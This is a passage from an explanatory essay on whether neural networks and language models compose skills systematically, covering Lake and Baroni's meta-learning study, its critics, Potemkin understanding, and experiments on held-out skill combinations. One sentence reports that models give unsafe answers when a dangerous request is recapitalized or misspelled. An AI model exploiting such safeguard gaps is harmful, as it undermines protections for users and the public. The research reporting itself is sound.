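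Lake and Baroni later gave a network that experience. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, first tested people on an invented language. Some words stood for colored circles, so that "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The others were instructions:

| Phrase | Meaning | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dax fep | red red red | repeat the color before "fep" three times |
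| wif blicket dax | green red green | put the first color on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | reverse the order of the two sides |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | apply "blicket", then reverse |

The 25 participants saw 14 examples and then had to work out the meanings of 10 new phrases. They were right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Some errors followed a pattern, such as giving exactly one color per word.

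The network was a small transformer, the same general type as modern language models, with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 invented languages. For each one, the network saw some examples and answered questions about new phrases, which gave it practice at learning a language from examples. They call this meta-learning for compositionality. They then froze the network and tested it on the language that people had seen. In the best of ten training runs, the network got every answer right when it gave its most likely response. When it sampled responses according to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right overall and 77.8% on the longer answers.

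These scores are remarkably close to the human ones, but Lake and Baroni partly built the closeness in. They trained the network to make mistakes of the same kinds as people, at about the same rate. The results on two existing tests are more convincing because they involved no imitation of people. One was SCAN. The other, COGS, asks for the logical meaning of English sentences. Here are the error rates in percent for the same type of network with ordinary training and with practice:

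| Test | Ordinary training | With meta-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, new words and new uses of words | 6.08 | 0.87 |

For these tests, Lake and Baroni changed what the words meant from one practice round to the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples each time. This improved results greatly, but the network still got everything wrong on longer sequences in SCAN and new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks but doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalization that the network never practiced.

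*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports them on the first point. It reports that a network trained in a similar way did well on combinations of colors and animals that were missing from its examples.

### Small changes to the invented language

Goodale and Mascarenhas do not accept that this meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. One reason is that the method, even if it produces systematic behavior, does not explain why a trained network must be systematic. They also tested the network that Lake and Baroni described as perfectly systematic, a version trained only on correct answers.

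The study kept the original language and examples but asked about 100 different phrases, testing each one with every possible assignment of words to colors. A systematic learner's accuracy should not depend on whether "dax" means red or yellow. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

One phrase had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is a color that the examples show only by itself. "After" reverses the two sides, so the answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network did well on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which needs the same rules. On the first phrase it got 46% right, or 70% if answers that group the words differently also count. When yellow was the color shown only by itself, it got 16% right, compared with 62% for green.

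Lake replied to an early email from Goodale and Mascarenhas by suggesting that they shuffle the examples, in case the network had trouble with one particular order. Shuffling raised the score from 46% to 64%, or 86% with the other grouping. Yellow was still the worst color, at 41%. They see the improvement itself as a sign of fragility, because the order of the examples shouldn't matter either.

The 25 phrases that the network always got wrong may be weaker evidence against systematic behavior than they seem, because a learner that consistently grouped the words in a way the experimenters did not intend would also score zero on them. The 24 phrases with mixed results are stronger evidence, because whether the network got a phrase right depended on which word stood for which color.

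Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed one rule. Lake and Baroni's practice languages included instructions with outputs of two to eight circles, and the network could learn to repeat a color two to eight times, but not once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a color four times, although it had practiced with three and five.

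The failure at nine fits the limits that Lake and Baroni stated, because the network had never produced nine circles. The failure at four is harder to excuse. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that they did not run these tests on people, but it is hard to imagine an adult who understands "three times" and "five times" but not "four times".

### Two assessments from 2025

Researchers looking at the same evidence still disagree about how far neural networks have come. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) say in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that networks have not yet learned systematic composition. They found that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages used a combination of rules already present in the training languages, with only the words renamed. The network could therefore have memorized the combinations and learned only to match names to rules. It got 41%, 52% and 54% right on its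 three worst languages, and on the worst it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

These three were the worst of 200, so they are weak evidence about the typical case. The network also seems to have been the version that Lake and Baroni trained to make human-like mistakes, which would explain some of its errors, though probably not mixing up "twice" and "thrice". The paper's distinction between two kinds of error is more useful. A learner with one wrong assumption makes the same mistake wherever the assumption applies, and might do everything else correctly. An unsystematic learner makes errors that follow no rule. Woydt and colleagues think the second kind is much worse, because nobody can predict or easily correct it.

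Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, are much more positive. They write that a gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before". In their view, a large language model does not come across in conversation as the piecemeal mind that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. As an example of a model combining ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, they give a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

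This example is weaker than their general argument. Mishra had published a rhymed version of the proof in 2010, and even a new poem would be only one success, whereas systematicity concerns how successes are related. Griffiths and colleagues also cite evidence that models are not neatly systematic, such as unsafe responses to a dangerous request when its capitalization is changed or a word is misspelled. They add that people are imperfect too, since both people's and models' judgments of an argument's logic depend partly on whether its conclusion is believable.

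The two assessments also concern different systems. Woydt and colleagues studied one tiny network trained only on artificial languages. Large language models have seen an enormous variety of tasks and may have had something like Lake and Baroni's practice along the way. Even so, Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 got only 58% right on the invented language in Lake and Baroni's own supplementary tests. Many newer models reason step by step before they answer, which lets them check and correct a guess. Woydt and colleagues see this ability as the most promising route to systematic behavior.

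### Potemkin understanding

Teachers can usually judge understanding from a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people and why it might not for models. People misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (the correct pattern is 5, 7 and 5) will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a single question will expose it.

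Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people could have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that anyone with an interpretation in F who answers them all correctly must have f\*. A model whose possible interpretations differ from those in F can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

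In the main example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in the scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not. A person might fail to define ABAB or be bad at finding rhymes, but would be unlikely to explain the scheme correctly, fail to follow it, and then recognize the failure.

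To find out how common such cases are, they tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the sonnet and slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. They then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly went wrong when using it:

| Task | Example | Failure rate |
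| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Do these two words make a slant rhyme? | .55 |
| Generate | Write an example that meets certain conditions | .40 |
| Edit | Complete a partly hidden haiku | .40 |

The first figure is on a different scale. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 would mean chance performance. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

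The generation tasks in literature were small mashups. A model might have to illustrate a technique with a passage that was about friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". Each model did at most 12 of these tasks, so GPT-4o's failure rate of .25 in literature means about three failures. Some may have happened because of the extra conditions, not because the model misunderstood the technique. The extra conditions seem to have mattered in game theory too, where Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task but misclassified only about 18% of examples.

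### How strong is the Potemkin result?

The main weakness is that no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, and many are persuasive. But even for people, defining a concept correctly is doubtful evidence of understanding it. Many students can define iambic pentameter and then write lines that do not scan, or define a Nash equilibrium but fail to construct a game with a specified equilibrium.

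Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they counted a model as having passed the keystone only if it had also classified several examples correctly. Under this stricter criterion, models did only modestly better on further examples, so adding questions to the test doesn't solve the problem, at least for these models and for classification.

Another test measured whether models agree with themselves. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged it without being told where it came from. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored .64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet .61. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored .03 and .04. This suggests that self-contradiction, the most striking kind of failure, was already much rarer in the reasoning models of early 2025. But DeepSeek-R1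 was no better than the others at editing, failing 52% of the tasks.

A second automatic check gave a different ranking. A model answered a question from a standard exam, wrote five related questions, answered those and then graded its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the nine models, .36 (lower is better), and o3-mini was among the weaker ones, with .66. One question was how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. The model correctly answered that they are third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when grading it. This shows poor grading at least as much as poor understanding of cousins. The two checks rank the models so differently that they can't both be good measures of a single thing called understanding.

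The theoretical point still holds despite these problems. When a person writes a good rhyming proof without copying it, the proof is a keystone, because nobody could write one without both knowing the argument and having an ear for rhyme. Readers amazed by a model's poem apply the same rule to the model without checking whether it holds for models.

### A grid of theorems and verse forms

One way to check is to ask a model to prove ten theorems in each of ten verse forms. The theorems could range from classics, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes and Cantor's that no list contains all the real numbers, to a small result from a recent paper. The forms could include couplets, limericks, sonnets, villanelles, and one the experimenter invents, such as five-line stanzas that rhyme ABCBA. A poem passes only if the proof is correct and the form is right.

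The experimenter also needs to test each theorem in prose and each form on an everyday subject, which adds 20 simpler tasks. Suppose a model proves a theorem in prose 90% of the time and writes correct sonnets about cats 80% of the time. If combining the two adds no difficulty and the two kinds of failure are independent, 72% of its sonnets about the theorem should pass. Each cell also needs several attempts, since ChatGPT's three tries for Mishra differed so much.

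Which cells a model passes is more informative than how many it passes. Imagine two models, with the theorems numbered from most to least famous and the forms from most to least common. Model A has learned the first eight theorems and the first seven forms, and can combine any of those theorems with any of those forms. Model B can prove all ten theorems in prose and write all ten forms about cats, but it can combine a theorem with a form only if their numbers add up to 11 or less.

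| Theorem | Forms that A manages | Forms that B manages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most famous) | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| 8 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 10 (least famous) | none | 1 |

A passes 56 cells and B passes 55. Although only B passes at least once with every theorem and every form, A does better on a version of the test with John and the girl. The test is to take two successes that differ in both theorem and form, and swap the forms. A passes both of the new cells every time, while B fails one of them in 495 of the 1,155 possible swaps, or 43%. For instance, B can write the least famous theorem in couplets and Euclid's in the rarest form, but not the least famous theorem in the rarest form.

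A's gaps are gaps in vocabulary, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, and its grid favors the view that models combine abilities flexibly. Surface recombination predicts B's grid, since success there depends on the model having seen plenty of similar text. But a staircase like B's could also come from difficulty. Obscure theorems often have longer proofs, and a human poet would also find a long proof in a strict form hardest. The list therefore needs some obscure but easy theorems and some rare but easy forms. If the model fails on those too, difficulty doesn't explain the pattern.

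Other arrangements are possible:

| Pattern of failures | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The same mistake in every form, such as claiming that the product of the primes plus one is always prime | The model has one wrong belief about the theorem and combines it correctly with each form |
| Scattered failures that move when the wording of the request changes | The model is unsystematic, like the network that did worse when the color was yellow |
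| Failures mainly in forms that leave little room, such as a single limerick | The form is too short for the argument |

The first of these would be a good sign for flexible combination, despite ten failures in a row. It would resemble the case of a person whose haikus all have the wrong middle line. Scattered failures would make it hardest to infer one success from another, because even many successes would not help predict which cell will fail next.

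Both A and B pass the famous cell in the top left corner, Euclid's proof in couplets. They give the same result in 81 of the 100 cells, and the 19 where they differ all involve at least one theorem or form from the less familiar half of its list. The Microsoft team tested two cells, the couplets and the Shakespearean dialogue, both in Euclid's row, and chose those cells itself. If the team had drawn cells at random, the success rate would have been a fair estimate for the rest of the grid, regardless of how the model produced its answers.

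A theorem's fame is only a proxy for how often it appears in a model's training data, and a verse form that looks rare may be popular on some poetry forum. Using an invented form and a new theorem reduces this problem, but only control over the training data removes it.

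## Experiments that hold out combinations of tasks

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 had seen a rhymed proof about primes before it wrote one. Researchers who choose a model's training data know exactly what it has seen. They can teach it the parts, leave some pairings of those parts out of the training data, and then test it on these held-out combinations. If the model knows the parts and no shortcut gives the answer, success on these combinations is compositional generalization.

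In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment with facts. They took the structure of a large database and gave everything in it a fictional name, so no model could know the facts beforehand. They then divided the facts among simulated experts, each of whom wrote about only one area. Suppose one expert knows that Ana Drusk wrote the novel *Veltor*, and another knows that she was born in Oum. Neither can say where the author of *Veltor* was born, but a model trained on both experts' writing has seen both facts needed to answer.

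The model, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, learned the single facts almost perfectly. It also trained on 80,000 two-step facts that lay within one expert's area. On two-step questions that crossed from one expert to another, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple word statistics. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. It got over 60% when it wrote out the middle step (Ana Drusk) before answering, which turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones.

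### From three skills to five

Zhao and colleagues used the same design with writing skills from Skill-Mix, the test in which a model must show k skills in a short text. They fine-tuned (trained further) two open models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 13,957 GPT-4 texts that had earned full marks. About 4,100 of the texts showed one skill, 6,300 showed two and 3,600 showed three.

Only 53 literary and rhetorical skills appeared in the texts with two or three skills. The other 48, from categories such as logic, theory of mind and common sense, appeared only in single-skill texts. The models therefore practiced each of these 48 skills alone but never practiced combining them. These are the percentages of full marks on combinations of the 48:

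| Model | Fine-tuning | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-13B | None | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Single-skill texts | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Texts with 1 to 3 skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | Single-skill texts | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | Texts with 1 to 3 skills | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

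Training LLaMA on single skills raised its score on those skills from 46% to 87% but hardly changed its score on combinations of three skills. Training it to combine literary skills helped it combine logical ones, and also helped it combine four or five skills, though no training example combined that many.

Zhao and colleagues call what the models learned a "meta-skill", but it may be something quite specific, such as how to show more than one skill in a single sentence. Skill-Mix's length limit makes this necessary in some sentences, and only the training texts with several skills demonstrate it. Training on texts that combined more skills also helped more than training on more texts. After training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which showed three skills, LLaMA got full marks on 11% of four-skill tasks drawn from the whole list of skills. After training on about 10,000 texts with only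 one or two skills, it got full marks on 1%.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues controlled only the fine-tuning data, and both models had already been trained on a large part of the web, where some of these combinations probably occur. Transfer between categories also seems to weaken on harder tasks. In a version without common skills, the team added about 1,000 four-skill texts to the training data, presumably built from the same literary and rhetorical skills. Mistral's score on five literary and rhetorical skills rose from 0% to 23%, while its score on five skills from the other categories went from 3% to 2%. Zhao and colleagues write that the two groups improved at the same rate, which fits the easier tasks but not this result.

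### Why success can appear suddenly

Some abilities, which can appear to include writing a rhyming proof, seem to arrive all at once as models improve. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) offers an explanation from diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into images. The researchers trained such models on simple synthetic images, so they knew which combinations of concepts the training data contained. The models first memorized the training images and then learned to produce combinations further and further from them. The ability to produce a new combination depended on the product of the model's abilities on the individual concepts, so it emerged suddenly.

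Suppose a picture has to get both the color and the shape right, and the model gets each right half the time. If the errors are independent, both are right in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of pictures. The effect is much stronger when a task has many parts:

| Success on each part | Success on all of 2 parts | Success on all of 8 parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 49% | 5.8% |
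| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% |

As the success rate on each part rises from 50% to 80%, success on the eight-part task rises by only 16 points. The next 15 points of improvement on each part add almost 50. Someone who tests only the whole task would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a rapid rise.

GPT-4's poem about primes has eight couplets. If a model writes an acceptable couplet 70% of the time, about one poem in 17 will be acceptable throughout. At 95%, about two in three will be. A newer model can therefore seem to have gained the ability to write rhyming proofs when it has only become more reliable at each couplet.

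But multiplying the success rates for single skills does not fully explain how well models combine them. After training on texts with one to three skills, LLaMA showed a single one of the 48 skills correctly 96% of the time. Multiplying gives 92% for two skills and 82% for five, but LLaMA scored 78% and 2%. Related errors probably don't explain a gap this large. Fitting five skills into four sentences is hard even for a model that has mastered all five. A better formula would include another factor for the ability to combine skills, which Zhao and colleagues improved by giving the models practice at it.

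### Learning to combine by trial and error

Arora thinks the parrot view can't explain the success of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct attempts at automatically graded problems. Critics reply that this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. According to *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they point out that the trained model's lead over the original shrinks when both get many attempts at each problem.

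Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that change strings. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns that into "ttaacc". The model learned the separate functions first and then went through reinforcement learning. One of the team's dataset lists on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has 500,000 training problems that apply one function, 500,000 that apply two in a row, and test problems that apply eight. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can gain new skills during reinforcement learning by composing ones they already have.

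*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* answers the critics' point about repeated attempts more directly. It uses a small model whose entire training data is known and consists of chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning based only on whether its final answers were right, the model solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before that training, even with far more attempts. Training the model on its own correct attempts instead helped at first and then stopped helping.

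However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning taught no composition. Each problem chained several small calculations in a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around (with seven elements, 5 + 4 is 2). Some calculations ran a formula forward and others worked backward from its result. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts if its earlier training included two-part chains. But if that training taught only the separate calculations, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement. The paper acknowledges a tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

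The length of the first chains in training might explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem that the model fails every time. Suppose a model that has never chained anything solves a two-part chain 5% of the time by luck and a four-part chain 0.25% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 34% chance of solving the two-part chain at least once, but only a 2% chance for the four-part chain. Yuan and colleagues included level 2 problems in training, so their model could start with short chains, while the model in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different tasks and models.

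### Parts and wholes

Reinforcement learning on individual skills is often not enough to teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to train the same model, usually the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One group of models practiced single operations on data structures, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3] (positions count from zero). The other practiced sequences of operations, such as making that insertion, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

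Practice on single operations improved performance on those operations but transferred poorly to sequences, while practice on sequences improved both. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions than when it repeated insertions. The same pattern appeared in two other model families, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and in a small test in which models had to call several software tools to answer one request.

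The difference was largest when a task split into branches that the model had to merge. Models had to summarize a list by recursively summarizing each half and combining the two summaries. All the models were almost perfect on the separate operations. On the whole task, models that had practiced only those operations did little better than the untrained model, and their scores soon fell to almost zero as the lists got longer. Models that had practiced the whole task did much better, although they also got worse quickly on long lists.

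He, Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit on how often a model can fail:

failure rate on the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C measures how well practice on single operations covers the situations that come up in the whole task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and it grows if the task leads to situations that were rare in practice. With perfect coverage, a model that errs on 1% of single operations could fail up to 20% of 20-step tasks. In the worst case, a model that has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, one after another, always gets exactly one insertion wrong, so it scores 95% on single insertions and 0% on the whole task. It is easier to infer single-step skill from success on the whole task, because a model that usually completes the whole task must usually get its first step right.

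He, Li and colleagues also tested tasks that needed an operation the model had not practiced. One group of models had learned to build search trees, which put smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. The researchers then asked these models to build a tree of points in a plane, which requires splitting the points by one coordinate at a time. Practice at combining the old operations improved the models' results only slightly, while training directly on the new task helped much more.

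Other evidence on training with parts is more favorable. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, X is the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7, and the second problem contains a number Y that is 6 less than X. Before training on such pairs, they compared an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters to a version of it already trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. That training had raised accuracy by 2.3 points on ordinary problems and by 6.6 points on joined ones.

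Most of this follows from multiplying the success rates on the two problems. If the problems in a pair are equally hard and the errors are independent, an improvement of 2.3 points on each can raise success on the pair by at most about 4.6 points. The rest may have arisen because ordinary training also taught the model something about chaining, or because the problems in the pairs differed in difficulty. An ordinary mathematics problem usually takes several steps, so practicing one does not train an isolated part the way practicing a single list insertion does.

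Training on joined problems also improved ordinary problem solving. On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.5% after training on the joined problems and 23.3% after the same kind of training on the original ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.4% and 25.2%.

### Longer, combined and unconventional

Many of these successes involve a longer version of a familiar chain. Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse solving longer chains with composition. They study Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 with (3 × 5) + 7. They draw each solution as a tree and treat every branch as a reusable skill, so they can track a solution's shape as well as its length.

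Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separate three kinds of generalization in mathematics, taking the idea from Margaret Boden's types of creativity:

| Kind | Training problem | Test problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in a regular octagon | Count the rectangles in a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common factor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
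| Transformative | Count five-letter words from three c's, two a's and two t's, case by case | Count words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters |

In the compositional example, the polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The solver has to extend the idea of a common factor from integers to polynomials, because running the integer method and then the root-finding method would not work. In the transformative example, counting by cases becomes impractical as n grows. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that would need n copies of the same letter.

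OMEGA has 40 generators that produce problems and their correct answers. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on each kind of problem, the models showed notable improvement on exploratory problems, limited improvement on compositional ones, and little or none on transformative ones.

This result is compatible with the successes on strings and symbols because the experiments combine skills in different ways. In Yuan and colleagues' task, the model finishes f and then applies g to the result. Sun and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after another. Their models probably also saw polynomial divisors in their original training data, so the limited improvement is more striking.

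Narrow practice did not lead these models to a new strategy on transformative problems, but their failure doesn't set a limit for models in general. In 2026, an OpenAI model made at least as big a change of approach when it used algebraic number theory on Erdős's plane geometry problem.

### Teaching the parts in the prompt

Researchers can also teach the parts in the prompt, without further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks and a few examples of the combined task, then asked a new combined question. In one of nine tests, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". "Dry Lie" with an asterisk becomes "Wet Stand", and "Sad Less" with a hash sign becomes "Less Sad". "Rich Humble" with both signs should become "Proud Poor". The symbols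 don't have these meanings in ordinary text, so the models had to learn them from the prompt.

More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually hurt. When the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model fell by 7.5%. Liu and colleagues found that when the models made errors, they had often performed only one of the two tasks. The more examples the prompt contained of replacing words with their opposites, the more likely the model was to do only that.

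Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not solve the problem. Given "Grow Respect" with both signs, a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. The second step should only have swapped the words, but the model also replaced them with their opposites again and got "Respect Grow". Labeling the steps and rewriting every simple example as a combined example with a gap did help. An example of swapping became "Step 1: ???", "Step 2: Sad Less", "Step 3: Less Sad". This beat the plain prompt for 11 of the 12 models and raised one 65-billion-parameter model from 63% to 76%. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, which may not need this help.

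*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a theory of why dividing a task into steps helps. It treats a model as a statistician who reads the examples in a prompt and works out which known task they illustrate. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fits only "name the largest city", so the answer is New York. In this theory, each good example multiplies the odds in favor of the right task.

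A task that was never in the training data starts with a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. So in theory the model can never recognize the whole task, however many examples it sees. But if a plan divides the task into K familiar steps, the model only has to recognize each step. Tong and colleagues show that the total error is then at most the sum, over the steps, of

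β × e^(−αN) + ε

where N is the number of examples, α is how clearly each example identifies the step, β is how hard the step is to identify at the start, and ε is how far the real model departs from the ideal statistician. If β is 1 and α is 0.5, the first term is 14% with four examples and 0.7% with ten. The errors add up, so four steps with 2% error each give at most 8%, but a single step with 30% error can ruin the plan.

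Tong and colleagues illustrated this with seven-digit addition, using a model with 3 billion parameters that they had trained on six-digit addition. To add 3,456,789 and 1,234,567, a good plan first adds 345,678 and 123,456 to get 469,134. It then multiplies by ten, adds the last digits (9 + 7 = 16) and combines the results into 4,691,356. They had trained the model on every operation in this plan. Another plan required intermediate seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, and the model did worse with that plan than when it answered directly. Tong and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the plan, so their theory does not explain how a model would find one.

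Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to find the plan itself. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model reads and which tools it can use. In theirs, the main model writes a short program that cuts a long document into pieces and sends each one to a fresh copy of the model, so the main model never reads the whole document. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, the system also handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the same model improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. The learned strategy also carried over between subjects, for example from searching for similar writing styles to searching for similar mathematics, because both tasks can be divided in the same way.

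### How much a chain resembles a rhyming proof

Across these experiments, a model can know the parts of a task perfectly and still fail to combine them, and examples of combining help much more than further practice on the parts themselves. Models are also more likely to succeed when they can finish one step and write down the result before starting the next. The results differ on whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining parts or can only extend an ability it already has, and on how much practice on the parts helps.

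Nearly all of these experiments test chains of skills, like those in Skill²-Bench, where a model can finish with one skill before it starts on the next. But a line of a rhyming proof requires the model to use logic and rhyme at the same time. The theory of Tong and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to a model that composes couplets directly, because there are no separate steps to recognize.

A model that writes the proof in prose and then turns it into verse splits the task into two steps. The second step is still hard because the model has to keep the whole argument while changing every sentence. That step is familiar only if the model has often put other arguments into verse.

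Skill-Mix is closer to the rhyming proof, because one sentence often has to show two skills at once. The merging task in He, Li and colleagues' study is in between, since the model can finish each branch separately but needs both results at the merge. Their study also provides a little evidence that adding a form makes a task harder, even when the content is a plain chain of operations. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got substantially fewer answers right when software forced it to write them in JSON, and requiring it to show each intermediate state in a fixed format also lowered accuracy. He, Li and colleagues dropped both requirements.

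The same design would add the control over training data that the ten-by-ten grid of theorems and verse forms lacks. Researchers could invent all the theorems and forms themselves, then train a small model from scratch on prose proofs of every theorem and on verse about everyday subjects in every form. They would add 70 of the 100 pairings of theorem and form to the training data and test the model on the other 30. Leaving out all 100 would probably make the test unfair, since the other experiments suggest that models need to see some examples of combining during training.

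A harder test would keep one proof out of verse, like the 48 skills that Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on only in isolation. If the model could write that proof in any of the ten forms without losing a step, the researchers would know that it had learned to write arguments in verse and had not copied the poem.
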